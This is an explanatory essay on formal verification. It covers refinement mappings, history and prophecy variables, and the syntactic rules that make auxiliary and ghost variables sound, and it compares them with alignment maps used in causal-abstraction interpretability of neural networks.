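# Soundness conditions on auxiliary variables compared with unrestricted alignment maps for neural networks

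## Background: mapping a system to a simpler description

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers intend. The designers write a specification, which is a simple description of what the system should do, and a verifier proves that a much more detailed description of the program or circuit conforms to it. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies trained neural networks. A network's rules come from training rather than from a programmer, and they are stored as a very large collection of numbers. Researchers then try to work out what procedure those numbers encode.

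Program verification and neural network interpretability both rely on a map, a function that takes a state of a complicated system and returns a state of a simpler one. A verifier maps a program's memory to the variables of its specification, and an interpretability researcher maps a network's internal activity to the variables of an algorithm. A map can fit for bad reasons, though. Verifiers sometimes have to add variables to a system before any map will fit, and for decades they have had rules that keep such additions harmless. Interpretability has no settled rules of this kind. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. It is therefore worth asking whether the rules from verification could help interpretability.

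### States, steps and specifications

A state is an assignment of values to variables, and a behavior is a sequence of states that describes one complete run of a system. Each pair of successive states is a step. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2022) treats all behaviors as infinite, so a system that stops repeats its last state forever. A specification is a condition on behaviors that allows some and excludes the rest. Verifiers usually write it as a condition on the first state and a condition on every step. The step condition relates the old values of the variables to the new ones.

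Take a digital clock that shows only the hour. Its one variable, hr, starts at some whole number from 1 to 12. With a prime to mark the new value, the condition on steps is

hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1,

so that 12 comes after 11 and 1 comes after 12.

This specification is wrong, although it looks right. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, explains why with a story about a mathematician in hospital. The friends who visit bring a clock with tape over the minute display and describe it by the condition above. On a later visit they remove the tape and give a second specification, in which min′ = (min + 1) mod 60 and hr advances only when min is 59. The patient objects that removing the tape cannot have changed what the hour display does, but the hours that the second specification allows violate the first. The first requires hr to change at every step, while under the second,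 59 of every 60 steps leave it unchanged.

The repair is to let the hour clock take steps in which nothing happens:

hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1 or hr′ = hr.

A stuttering step is one that leaves all of a specification's variables unchanged. *Stuttering Steps* (Lamport, 2018) compares a behavior to a video of the system. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, but the video is still a valid one of the same system. A specification that ruled out the extra frames would also constrain everything else in the world. If the minute had to change at every step, no clock anywhere could display seconds. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) points out that this would be true even if the minutes were on a desk clock and the seconds on a phone in someone's pocket.

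Allowing stuttering also allows the clock to stop. Designers who want to rule this out add a requirement that the clock keep advancing, which verifiers prove separately.

One specification implements another if the second allows every behavior that the first allows. With stuttering steps allowed, the hour-minute clock implements the hour clock. The hour clock does not implement the hour-minute clock, because its specification puts no condition on min and so allows behaviors in which the minutes change arbitrarily.

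Many specifications also need internal variables, which an outside observer cannot see, to describe how the external, observable variables change. In Lamport's story, the clock breaks, and the hour and minute displays on its replacement do not change at quite the same instant, so it may read 7:59, then 7:00, then 8:00. A reading of 7:00 could then mean either seven o'clock, with 7:01 to follow, or the middle of the change to eight. No condition on hr and min alone can separate the two cases, so Lamport adds an internal variable, chg, that is true while the clock is changing from one hour to the next.

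The patient asks where on the clock to look for chg. It doesn't have to be anywhere on the clock, which only has to behave as if it had a hidden third display. The finished specification hides chg, so it allows a sequence of readings whenever some sequence of values for chg would make the steps valid.

### Refinement mappings

A specification can allow infinitely many behaviors, each of them infinitely long, so nobody can establish implementation by going through them. A refinement mapping reduces the job to single states and single steps. It is a function *f* from the implementation's states to the specification's states that keeps the external variables fixed and meets two conditions:

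1. If *s* is an initial state of the implementation, *f*(*s*) is an initial state of the specification.
2. If the implementation can step from *s* to *t*, then the step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*) is either one that the specification allows or one that changes nothing.

Given both, a whole run follows by induction. The first state lands on a permitted first state, each later step lands on a permitted step or on no step, and the image of the run is a behavior that the specification allows. (A third condition deals with requirements that something eventually happen, such as the requirement that the clock never stop.)

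For the two clocks, the mapping drops the minutes, so 7:42 maps to 7. The first condition holds because both clocks start at an hour between 1 and 12. The second condition also holds. When min is not 59, the hour stays the same and the step maps to a stuttering step. When min is 59, the hour advances as the hour clock requires.

Most refinement mappings have to do more than discard part of the state. They may change how the system represents its data. In one of Lamport's examples, the program stores a number as a list of digits, lowest first, and the mapping sends the list 1, 2, 3 to the number 321. They may also compute a summary. Lamport and Merz describe a machine that reads integers one at a time and, after each, outputs the average of all the integers so far. Its external variables are *in*, which holds either the current input or a marker for "ready", and *out*. One version of the machine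 has two internal variables, the running total and the count, which it updates when it produces an output. The other stores the entire list of inputs. The mapping that shows the list version implements the totals version sends the list to its sum and length, leaving out the newest entry until its average has been output. For example, after the inputs 3 and −2 and both outputs, the mapping sends the list 3, −2 to a total of 1 and a count of 2, and *out* is 1/2 in both versions.

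This mapping would fail if the second condition had to hold for every conceivable pair of states. Suppose `in` holds 5 while the list is 3, 4. The list version next outputs 3.5, the average of its list. The mapping leaves out the waiting entry and gives a total of 3 and a count of 1, so the totals version would add the 5 and output 8/2 = 4 instead. But the list version never reaches this state, because any number that arrives in `in` is also added to the end of the list.

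The condition on steps needs to hold only between reachable states, which are states that occur in some run of the system, because implementation is a claim about behaviors and the system's behaviors contain only reachable states. In practice, a verifier finds an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state. Here, part of the invariant is that a waiting input equals the last entry of the list. The proof is again by induction. The invariant holds at the start, and every step preserves it. The verifier may then assume the invariant when checking a step.

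One specification can implement another even when no refinement mapping exists. The two averaging machines have the same visible behavior, but a total and a count do not determine the list they came from, so no function can recover the list version's state from the totals version's. In such cases, verifiers add auxiliary variables, which serve only the proof.

### Networks, algorithms and interventions

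A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron holds a number called its activation, and the vector of all activations in a layer is called a hidden state. Sutter and colleagues write a network as a chain of functions. The first maps the input to a hidden state, each middle function maps one hidden state to the next, and the last maps the final hidden state to probabilities for the possible outputs.

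Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since they have every weight and can compute every activation. But they lack a description that a person can follow, and a way to tell whether such a description is faithful to the network or merely plausible.

Researchers write the candidate description as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. The circuit thus computes whether the two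 pairs show the same relation, with both equal or both unequal. Psychologists have used this task to test abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. For example, if B2 is held at 1, C depends only on the first pair. Similarly, in a network, a researcher can fix some of the activations in a hidden state and let the later layers compute from there. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the system on a source input, records an internal value, and puts that value in place during a run on a different, base input.

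Geiger and colleagues pair the circuit with a tiny hand-built network. Its first hidden state has four activations. Two of them hold the difference between the first two inputs, taken in each direction with negative results set to 0, so both are 0 when the pair matches. The other two do the same for the second pair. Write d₁ for the sum of the first two activations and d₂ for the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute

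|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂),

again with negative results set to 0. The result is 0.01 if exactly one pair mismatches and 0 otherwise, and an output of 0 counts as C = 1. Now take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source, and move only the part that concerns the second pair.

| Run | Hidden state | Network's output | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
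| Source input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base input, second pair's value from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Neither input by itself gives C = 1, but the circuit predicts that the mixture will, and the network's output matches. Observing ordinary runs could not have provided this evidence, because it concerns how the network uses an internal value after someone has changed it.

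A hidden state, like a program's state, is reachable if some input produces it without intervention. The hidden state in the table's last row is reachable because the input 1, 1, 1, 1 also produces it. In a larger network, a mixed hidden state may be unreachable, even though each of its pieces comes from a real run.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a corresponding intervention on the network's internals with a matching effect. The hand-built network makes this matching easy because it keeps B1 and B2 in separate neurons. Trained networks tend to spread such information over many neurons, so researchers have to re-encode the hidden state with an alignment map before they can find anything to exchange.

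### What each map is for

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. It has a variable D1 for whether the first pair matches and a variable D2 for the final answer, which is computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2. No variable represents whether the second pair matches. The two circuits give the same output for every input.

The circuits are interchangeable to a verifier who counts only the inputs and the output as external. A refinement mapping is used to establish whether the specification allows the system's visible behavior, and the internal variables, like chg on the replacement clock, are not meant to describe what is inside the device. In interpretability, researchers already know the outputs and want to find out which of the algorithms that would produce them the network runs. The two circuits are competing answers to that question. The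 exchange in the table distinguishes them, at least if nobody re-encodes the variables first. If a researcher copies the value of D1, D2 or both from the source run into the base run of the second circuit, the output stays at 0.

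## History variables and the condition that makes an added variable harmless

A refinement mapping shows that the list version of the averaging machine implements the totals version. The totals version also implements the list version, but the verifier must add a variable before a refinement mapping can show this.

### Two runs that end in the same state

If the totals version receives the inputs 3 and then −2, and outputs an average after each, it ends with *in* at "ready", *out* at 1/2, a total of 1 and a count of 2. The inputs 0 and 1 leave it in the same state. A refinement mapping is a function of the state, so it would have to send this state to a single list, even though the inputs differed.

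The steps of each run determine which list the state must map to. The list version starts with an empty list. Every step of these runs changes *in*, and a refinement mapping keeps external variables fixed, so no step can map to a stuttering step. When *in* changes from "ready" to 3, the list version's only matching step appends 3. When *in* changes back, the list stays the same. Two more steps produce the list 3, −2, and the same reasoning gives 0, 1 for the other run. One state cannot map to both lists, so no refinement mapping exists.

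This direction matters because designers often prefer the list version as the specification. Lamport considers it arguably the clearest description of the system, since it defines each output as the average of everything entered so far. An implementation doesn't need to keep all those numbers. Lamport's example implementation doesn't even store the total, which the program can recover by multiplying the last average by the count. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, concede that a specification can be criticized for keeping more of the past than its implementation needs, but point out that the extra information sometimes makes the specification simpler.

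### Putting the list back

The remedy is to add a variable to the totals version that records what the mapping needs. Lamport and Merz call it *h*. It starts as the empty list, an input step appends the new number to it, and an output step leaves it alone:

- input step: *h*′ = *h* with *in*′ appended
- output step: *h*′ = *h*

Nothing else about the machine changes.

| After | *in* | *out* | Total | Count | *h* |
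|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ready | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Input of 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First output | ready | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Input of −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3, −2 |
| Second output | ready | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3, −2 |
| Second output, if the inputs were 0 and 1 | ready | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1 |

The last two rows used to be the same state and now differ in *h*. The refinement mapping simply sets the list to the value of *h*.

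Input steps then match because both machines append the same number. Output steps need a further condition, because the totals version computes its output from the total and the count, while the list version computes it from the list. The outputs agree if, whenever a number is waiting in *in*, the total plus that number equals the sum of *h* and the count plus 1 equals the length of *h*. This condition is an invariant. When the machine is ready for input, the total and count equal the sum and length of *h*. An input step adds the new number to *h* but leaves the total and count unchanged, and the output step that follows updates them to include that number.

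### What hiding the variable has to preserve

Strictly speaking, this proves something about a different system. The augmented totals version implements the list version, but the claim was about the totals version without *h*, and nobody is going to build *h* into the hardware or software. The result carries over only if adding *h* changed nothing that matters. Lamport and Merz require that the augmented specification, with the new variable hidden, be equivalent to the original, and they split this into two conditions:

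- **AV1.** Any behavior that meets the augmented specification's conditions on the initial state and on steps also meets the original's.
- **AV2.** Any behavior that meets the original's conditions on the initial state and on steps can be made to meet the augmented specification's, by adding stuttering steps and assigning new values to the added variable.

Requirements that something eventually happen do not appear here because the verifier leaves them unchanged. AV2 allows added stuttering steps for cases such as the hour clock from the previous section. To show that the hour clock implements an hour-minute clock with hidden minutes, a verifier has to insert 59 steps between one hour and the next. A history variable never needs added steps, so the verifier only has to fill in a value for *h* in each existing state.

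The proof uses AV2 but not AV1. For any behavior of the original totals version, AV2 guarantees a matching behavior of the augmented version with the same inputs and outputs. The refinement mapping turns that into a behavior of the list version, also with the same inputs and outputs. So the list version allows every input-output behavior that the original allows.

If AV1 failed, the augmented version would have extra behaviors. Suppose a mistake in adding *h* also let the machine output 0 at any time. The list version does not allow this, so the proof would fail even though the theorem is true. That would waste the verifier's time, but it could not make a false theorem look true. A failure of AV2 could, because some behavior of the original would have no counterpart in the augmented version. The refinement mapping would never be applied to that behavior, so the proof would not cover it, even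 if it violated the specification.

### A false theorem

We can see this happen by adding to the totals version a variable *r* that holds the most recent input. It starts at 0, an input step sets *r*′ = *in*′, and an output step leaves it unchanged. So far *r* is harmless. We now add the condition that an output step can occur only while *r* < 3.

With this condition in place, a verifier can prove that the machine never outputs a number greater than 2. The inputs are integers, so any input that gets as far as an output step is at most 2. Each output step therefore adds at most 2 to the total and exactly 1 to the count. By induction,

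total ≤ 2 × count,

and since each output is the new total divided by the new count, *out* never exceeds 2. The same result can be put in terms of implementation. Take a specification that lets *in* and *out* change in any way at all, provided that *out* stays at or below 2. A refinement mapping to it simply discards the total, the count and *r*, and it meets both of its conditions in every reachable state of the augmented machine.

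The theorem is false for the original machine, which outputs 3 as soon as somebody enters 3. The induction and the mapping are both correct. AV1 also holds, since the extra condition only removes steps and every remaining step was allowed before. AV2 fails because *r* has to be 3 after an input of 3, and then the output step cannot occur. No choice of values for *r* allows the behavior in which the machine outputs 3, so the augmented specification excludes the counterexample to the theorem.

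In the augmented version, a machine that has received a 3 waits forever, which the specification permits because systems may stop. Requiring every input to eventually produce an output would not expose the error. No augmented behavior containing an input of 3 could meet that requirement, so the specification would exclude all such behaviors, and the proof that *out* stays at or below 2 would still succeed.

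A stronger condition that prevented the output step from ever occurring would keep *out* at 0 forever, and the verifier could then "prove" that every average is 0.

### Assigned but never tested

Checking AV2 directly would mean considering every behavior of the original system, and refinement mappings exist to avoid that kind of work. Verifiers rely instead on a rule about how they write the new variable into the specification. They divide the condition on steps into separate actions, such as input and output, and then make only two kinds of addition:

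1. To the condition on the initial state, add *h* = *f*, where *f* is an expression in the original variables.
2. To each action, add *h*′ = *F*, where *F* is an expression that may use the old and new values of the original variables and the old value of *h*.

*F* can be different for each action. A theorem in Lamport and Merz's 2017 paper shows that a specification augmented in this way is equivalent to the original once *h* is hidden. The theorem's hypotheses are, in their words, "purely syntactic", so a reader can check them by looking at the formulas, without reasoning about what the system does.

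The rule satisfies AV1 because it only adds conditions. It satisfies AV2 because we can assign values to *h* along any behavior of the original, from left to right. The expression *f* gives the first value. At each later step, the *F* attached to the action that occurred gives the next value, and on a stuttering step *h* stays the same. If a step counts as two actions at once, either action's *F* can be used. This process can always continue because *h* appears only in the formulas that set it.

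The condition *r* < 3 breaks the rule because it can fail, and the rule forbids making a step depend on the result of a test. The verifier may still record the result, for instance in a variable whose new value is "true" if *in*′ < 3 and "false" otherwise, because every input gives that variable a value.

An older version of the rule constrains steps rather than formulas. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport treat the augmented state as a pair (*s*, *h*) of an original state and a value of the history variable. Besides matching the initial states, they mainly require that if the original system can step from *s* to *s*′, then from any augmented state (*s*, *h*) the augmented system can step to (*s*′, *h*′) for some *h*′. The added variable therefore never prevents a step that the original system could take. This condition is more permissive than the syntactic one because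 it allows several values of *h*′ instead of a single assigned one, but it requires a proof for each system. The false theorem fails it in the state where *in* and *r* are both 3, because the original machine can produce an output there and the augmented one cannot.

History variables are also useful when there is no second system to map to. Suppose the claim is that a variable *x* never equals 2 unless it equaled 1 earlier. No condition on the current value of *x* can express this. Lamport adds a variable *h* that starts as "false" and becomes "true" after any state in which *x* is 1. The claim then becomes an ordinary invariant, that *h* is true whenever *x* = 2. In principle, a history variable that stores the entire run so far can turn any claim that something bad never happens into an invariant. Lamport has never seen anyone do this, though, and doubts that it would work for any but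 the simplest systems.

### Owicki and Gries, and ghost code

The rule goes back to work on parallel programs. In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, Owicki and Gries (1976) proved each process correct as if it ran alone, then checked that no step of another process could falsify a statement used in that proof. This keeps the proofs manageable, but the method alone cannot prove some very simple programs correct.

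Suppose *x* starts at 0 and two processes each add 1 to it in a single indivisible step. The final value is 2. But the proof for each process can establish only that *x* is 0 or 1 before its addition and 1 or 2 afterwards, depending on whether the other process has already run. Together, the two proofs do not rule out a final value of 1, because *x* does not record which processes have finished. So the verifier adds two variables, *y* and *z*, both initially 0. One process sets *y* to 1 in the same step as its addition, and the other does the same with *z*. Now *x* = *y* + *z* at all times, and both *y* and *z* are 1 at the end, so *x* must be 2.

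Owicki and Gries call a set of variables auxiliary if its members appear in the program only in assignments to members of the set. Their rule lets the verifier delete all assignments to these variables after proving that whenever *P* is true at the start, *Q* is true if and when the program finishes. The result still holds for the shorter program, provided that neither *P* nor *Q* mentions an auxiliary variable. They did not claim to have invented such variables, and the earliest reference they had found was to work by Clint.

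Their definition allows an auxiliary variable to affect the value of another auxiliary variable but not of an ordinary one, and it excludes auxiliary variables from every condition that decides what the program does next. Their language has an "await" statement, which delays a process until some condition is true. The false theorem in effect describes a program that awaits *r* < 3 before each output. Since *r* then appears in a condition, it is not auxiliary, and the deletion rule does not apply.

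Even a variable that the program only assigns can make a proof unsound if the assignment has no result. *The Proof Method of Owicki & Gries* (Hannemann and Bredereke, 2004) repeats a counterexample from 1989, a program that simultaneously sets *x*, which qualifies as auxiliary, to 1/0 and *y* to 0. Division by zero is undefined, so the program never finishes, and the claim that *y* = 2 whenever it finishes is trivially true. With the assignment to *x* deleted, the program does finish, and *y* is 0. The remedy is to require that operations on auxiliary variables always produce a value. This requirement is AV2 again, because an update with no possible result blocks a step just as a failed test does.

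Modern verification tools have extended auxiliary variables to whole computations, known as ghost code. In *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich (2016) illustrate it with a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by carrying two consecutive ones, *a* and *b*, from call to call. Specifying it requires stating that *a* and *b* are the *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th Fibonacci numbers for some *k*, and "for some *k*" makes the proof harder to automate. So they pass *k* as an extra argument and increase it by 1 at each call, which lets the specification refer to *k* directly. After the proof, the compiler erases *k*, and the program computes the same numbers as before.

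Erasing ghost code is safe only if that code does not affect the ordinary computation. Ghost code may read ordinary data but may not change them, and ordinary computations may not use its results. Ghost code must also terminate. If a ghost loop ran forever, the program would never reach the code after it, and a verifier that considers only runs that finish could prove any statement about that later code. The real program, with the loop erased, would then run code that had not been effectively checked.

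Tests on ghost data can also be hard to spot, because a program can test a ghost variable without naming it. Filliâtre and colleagues give the example of a program that compares two data structures with ghost fields. If the structures differ only in those fields, they are unequal during the proof but equal after erasure, so erasure may change which branch the program takes.

To catch such cases automatically, Filliâtre and colleagues designed a type system, a set of rules that the compiler applies to every expression. It tracks which expressions are ghost and which might change ordinary data or fail to terminate, and it rejects any ghost expression that might do either. If the condition of an "if" statement is ghost, the whole statement counts as ghost, so a program that updated *out* only if a ghost variable was below 3 would not compile. They proved that erasure preserves the results of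 every program the type system accepts, and the verification tool Why3 uses a similar system. GNATprove, AdaCore's tool for the SPARK programming language, also checks that ghost code cannot affect what the rest of the program does. According to its *Ghost code* documentation, Creusot, a verifier for Rust programs, requires ghost blocks to terminate and restricts which outside variables they may read.

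### Who checks the rule in TLA+

TLA+, the language Lamport designed for writing specifications like the ones in this section, provides less automatic protection. Its users mostly rely on TLC, a model checker that searches through the behaviors of small versions of a system. In 2016, Ron Pressler asked on the TLA+ mailing list how anyone could be sure that an added variable was legitimate, and suspected that checking this was no easier than checking the original claim. Stephan Merz (2016), in *Correctness of refinement mapping*, replied that TLC does not check it. The guarantee comes from following the syntactic pattern, which has been proved sound in general. The rule in Merz's reply states only that the original specification implies the augmented one with its variable hidden, which is the direction the proof needs.

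Five years later, another user reported that TLC could easily show that an augmented specification implied the original, but there seemed to be no mechanical way to show the converse. TLC could thus check AV1, which cannot produce a false theorem, but the user had to establish AV2. Checking AV2 is difficult because the added variable is hidden, so a tool would have to establish that suitable values for it exist for every behavior of the original. Lamport notes that none of the current TLA+ tools handle the hiding operator, and that model checking formulas that contain it seems computationally infeasible.

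The user asked about history variables, for which the syntactic rule makes a search unnecessary. Leslie Lamport (2021), in *Multi-level refinement*, pointed to the theorem in the 2017 paper. Lamport added that anyone worried about having made a mistake should find the theorem's conditions easy to check with TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system. This check is optional, however, and TLC will accept a variable like *r* without reporting an error and then confirm that *out* never exceeds 2.

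## Prophecy variables and why predictions need a stricter rule

A history variable can supply a refinement mapping with any fact about the past. Some mappings need a fact about the future, and Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables in 1988 to supply it. Lamport and Merz call the original version elegant, but they could never use it on a realistic example. They have since designed prophecy variables that are easier to use.

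### One past, two futures

The plain machine is the totals version of the averaging machine with its inputs hidden, so that an observer sees only *out*. The undo machine is the same, except that it can also take an undo step, which discards a number waiting in *in* by setting *in* back to "ready" and leaves *out*, the total and the count unchanged. An observer cannot tell the two machines apart, because a discarded input never affects *out*. The undo machine therefore implements the plain one.

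No refinement mapping shows this. Suppose the undo machine has received 3 and output 3, and a 5 is now waiting. It may output next, which changes *out* to (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so the mapping must send the current state to one where the plain machine is about to output 4. But the undo machine may instead discard the 5 and leave *out* at 3. The plain machine's only step would change *out* to 4, so the undo step must map to a stuttering step. If a 7 arrives next, the undo machine outputs 5, while the plain machine can still only output 4.

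A history variable would not help. Both futures start from the same past, so any history variable would have the same value in both cases while the 5 was waiting.

The mapping would be easy to write if it could depend on whether the machine would discard the waiting number. Lamport and Merz add a variable *p* that predicts this and is always "do" or "undo". The mapping sends *in* to "ready" if *p* is "undo" and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so an input that the undo machine will discard never reaches the plain machine.

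| After | *in* | *out* | *p* | *in* after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | ready | 3 | undo | ready |
| Input of 5 | 5 | 3 | undo | ready |
| Undo | ready | 3 | do | ready |
| Input of 7 | 7 | 3 | do | 7 |
| Second output | ready | 5 | do or undo | ready |

A verifier can also solve this example by adding a stuttering step just before each output and mapping that step to the plain machine's input. As Lamport and Merz point out, this works only because the example unrealistically hides the inputs while showing the outputs.

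### The rule for predictions

To add a prophecy variable, the verifier chooses a set of actions to predict and gives each one a label from a set *P*. In the example, the actions are output and undo, and *P* contains "do" and "undo". The verifier then makes three kinds of addition:

1. To the condition on the initial state, add that *p* is in *P*.
2. To each predicted action with label *i*, add *p* = *i* and that *p*′ is in *P*.
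3. To every other action, add *p*′ = *p*.

So in the undo machine, an output step can occur only if *p* is "do", and an undo step only if *p* is "undo". Each of these steps fulfills the current prediction and makes a new one, which can be "do" or "undo". An input step doesn't change *p*.

The condition *p* = *i* is a test, like the *r* < 3 that led to the false theorem about averages. It is safe here because the verifier has to allow every value in *P* whenever a prediction is made. For any complete behavior of the original system, we can set *p* in each state to the label of the next predicted action, or to any label if no predicted action occurs again. Every test then succeeds, so the behavior is still allowed (AV2). The rule only adds conditions, so it allows no new behavior (AV1).

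Choosing values for *p* requires knowing the rest of the behavior, whereas choosing values for a history variable does not. This is legitimate because suitable values only need to exist for the behavior as a whole.

Suppose a verifier allows only the prediction "do", both at the start and after each output. Then no undo step can occur, so the augmented specification loses every behavior in which the machine discards an input. The proof that the undo machine implements the plain one would still reach a true conclusion, but only because each lost behavior happens to look the same from outside as one that remains. If the undo action had a bug that made *out* show "error", the same mistake would let the verifier prove that *out* is always a number, even though the real machine would show "error" the first time it discarded an input.

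If the machine keeps a queue of waiting inputs, a single prediction is not enough, so *p* becomes a list with one prediction for each input. An input step adds a number to the queue and a prediction, either "do" or "undo", to the list. The step that processes or discards the first number in the queue must match the first prediction, and it removes that prediction from the list. The refinement mapping keeps only the inputs marked "do". For example, it maps the queue 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 with the predictions do, undo, undo, do, undo to the queue 3, 4. Lamport and Merz extend the rule to sets and other structures of predictions, including infinite ones.

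### Predictions that cannot come true

For each behavior, one can look ahead and choose predictions that work, but other choices may fail completely. In an extreme example from Lamport and Merz, a variable *x* starts at 0 and every step adds 1. The verifier adds a prophecy variable *p* that predicts whether the next step will be this addition ("go") or an action whose condition is always false ("stop"). Once *p* is "stop", no further step is possible, so *x* never changes again.

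If the original specification allows the system to stop, the result is a behavior it already allowed. Suppose instead that the designers require *x* to keep increasing. A behavior in which *p* is ever "stop" cannot meet this requirement, so the augmented specification excludes it. The behaviors in which *p* is always "go" remain, and once *p* is hidden, they are exactly the behaviors that the original allows. The variable *r* also left its machine stuck, but after an input of 3, *r* had only one possible value, so no other choice could have let the machine continue.

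The augmented specification, however, is no longer machine closed. A specification is machine closed if every finite run that obeys its initial-state and step conditions can continue in a way that also meets its requirements about what must eventually happen. Here, a run that reaches "stop" has obeyed those conditions, but it has no continuation in which *x* keeps increasing.

Specifications of real systems should nearly always be machine closed. Otherwise, an implementation that chose its steps one at a time could reach a state from which it could no longer meet the specification. But nobody implements a specification that contains a prophecy variable, so Lamport and Merz conclude that its weirdness is harmless. They suggest that readers who find the argument hard to follow are thinking of the specification as a procedure that generates behaviors, when it is a condition that a whole behavior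 either meets or doesn't.

### Why the original version needed finitely many choices

Abadi and Lamport's original prophecy variables were history variables with time reversed. A history variable must allow every step of the original system from any old value of the variable to some new value, while a prophecy variable must allow every step to any new value from some old value. A verifier can therefore assign values along a finite run by choosing any value for the last state and working backwards, but an infinite behavior has no last state to start from.

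This gap can produce a false theorem. Take the system in which *x* starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, and which may stop or run forever. Add a variable *p* that starts at any natural number and falls by 1 at each step, so that no step can occur once it reaches 0. Working backwards never fails, because if *p* is 4 after a step, it can have been 5 before. Any run of *n* steps is still allowed, because *p* can start at *n*. But *p* can't keep falling forever, so the augmented specification excludes every behavior in which *x* increases forever. A verifier could then use it to wrongly prove that the system eventually stops.

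Every finite run survives, so this mistake cannot hide an error that shows up at a particular step, such as a wrong output. It affects claims about what happens in the long run. If the designers also required *x* to keep increasing, the augmented specification would allow no behaviors, so any claim about all of its behaviors would be true.

Abadi and Lamport ruled out such cases by allowing only finitely many values of the prophecy variable for each state of the original system. This is enough because of König's lemma, which says that an infinite tree contains an infinite path if each node has only finitely many branches. Fix an infinite behavior of the original system. Let each node at depth *n* be a valid way to fill in the variable for the first *n* states, and let its branches be the ways to fill in one more. Working backwards shows that the tree has nodes at every depth, so it is infinite.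 If each state has finitely many possible values, each node has finitely many branches, and the lemma gives an infinite path, which assigns a value to every state of the behavior. In the countdown example, the root has infinitely many branches, one for each starting value of *p*, and every path is finite.

The newer rule does not need this argument. Each prediction is about the next action from a given set, so we can read the correct value directly off the infinite behavior, and *P* may be infinite. The rule also excludes the countdown, because the condition *p*′ = *p* − 1 makes each value depend on the one before. Under the newer rule, a step that fulfills a prediction has to allow every value in *P* for the next, so one prediction never limits another. (Predictions about a whole run, such as how many steps it will take, need a separate device.)

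### A memory snapshot

Lamport and Merz also apply their rule to a simplified version of a 1993 algorithm by Yehuda Afek and colleagues. Several writers each have one memory register, and readers need a snapshot, which is the value of every register at a single moment. A reader can read only one register at a time, so a writer may change one register while the reader is reading another. Each write therefore stores a write number along with the value. The reader reads all the registers repeatedly until two passes in a row give the same result, then returns that result.

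The specification describes a read as three steps. The first begins the read, the second copies the whole memory at once, and the third returns the snapshot. The second step is internal, while the other two are visible from outside. The algorithm has no step that copies the whole memory at once, so the refinement mapping has to determine when in the run the copy occurs.

Suppose a reader has finished one pass and started the next by reading writer *w*'s register, which has not changed. Then *w* writes a new value. If nobody else writes, the second pass will match the first and the reader will return the old value of *w*'s register, so the internal step has to come before *w*'s write. But another writer, *u*, may change its own register before the reader reaches it. The passes will then differ, and if no more writes follow, the reader will make two further passes and return *w*'s new value,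 so the internal step has to come after *w*'s write. When *w* writes, the past does not determine whether the internal step should come before or after that write.

Lamport and Merz divide the proof in two with an intermediate specification. This specification keeps, for each reader, a list of every snapshot that has been correct at some time since the read began, and the read may return any of them. A history variable that stores this list is enough to show that the algorithm implements the intermediate specification. To show that the intermediate specification implements the original one, they add a prophecy variable that predicts the position in the list of the snapshot each reader will return. They also add a stuttering step when the memory first matches that snapshot, and map this step to the internal step.

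The prediction can be any positive integer, because there is no limit on how many writes can occur during a read. Most of these predictions are wrong, and some are impossible. If the prediction is 1,000 and only two writes occur, the read never finishes in that augmented behavior. The original behavior is still possible, because another augmented behavior has the right prediction.

### Predictions in program proofs

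*The Future is Ours* (Jung, Lepigre and colleagues, 2020) added prophecy variables to Iris, a framework for proving programs correct in separation logic, which can express that one part of a program has exclusive control of some resource. One example is a "lazy" coin, which a program flips only when someone first reads it. No user can distinguish it from a coin flipped at creation, so a verifier should be able to prove that a new coin already has a definite value, *b*, even though the program doesn't determine *b* until the first read.

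The verifier therefore adds two ghost commands to the program. The first, placed at creation, introduces a prophecy and lets the proof use its predicted value as *b*. The second, placed at the first reading, "resolves" the prophecy to the actual result of the flip. From then on, the proof may assume that *b* equals that result.

Creating a prophecy also creates an exclusive right to resolve it, and resolving it uses up that right. Without this restriction, two threads could resolve the same prophecy to different values. The proof would then contain both *b* = true and *b* = false, from which anything follows. (A more general kind predicts a sequence of values, and each resolution removes the first.)

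To prove that these rules are sound, Jung and colleagues also look ahead. They read the values to which the program resolved each prophecy from the record of an execution, and use them as the predictions. They consider only claims that nothing bad happens. Any violation of such a claim occurs in a finite execution, so the countdown problem does not arise. They also prove that a complete, verified program stays safe when its ghost commands are removed, and they checked all these proofs by computer.

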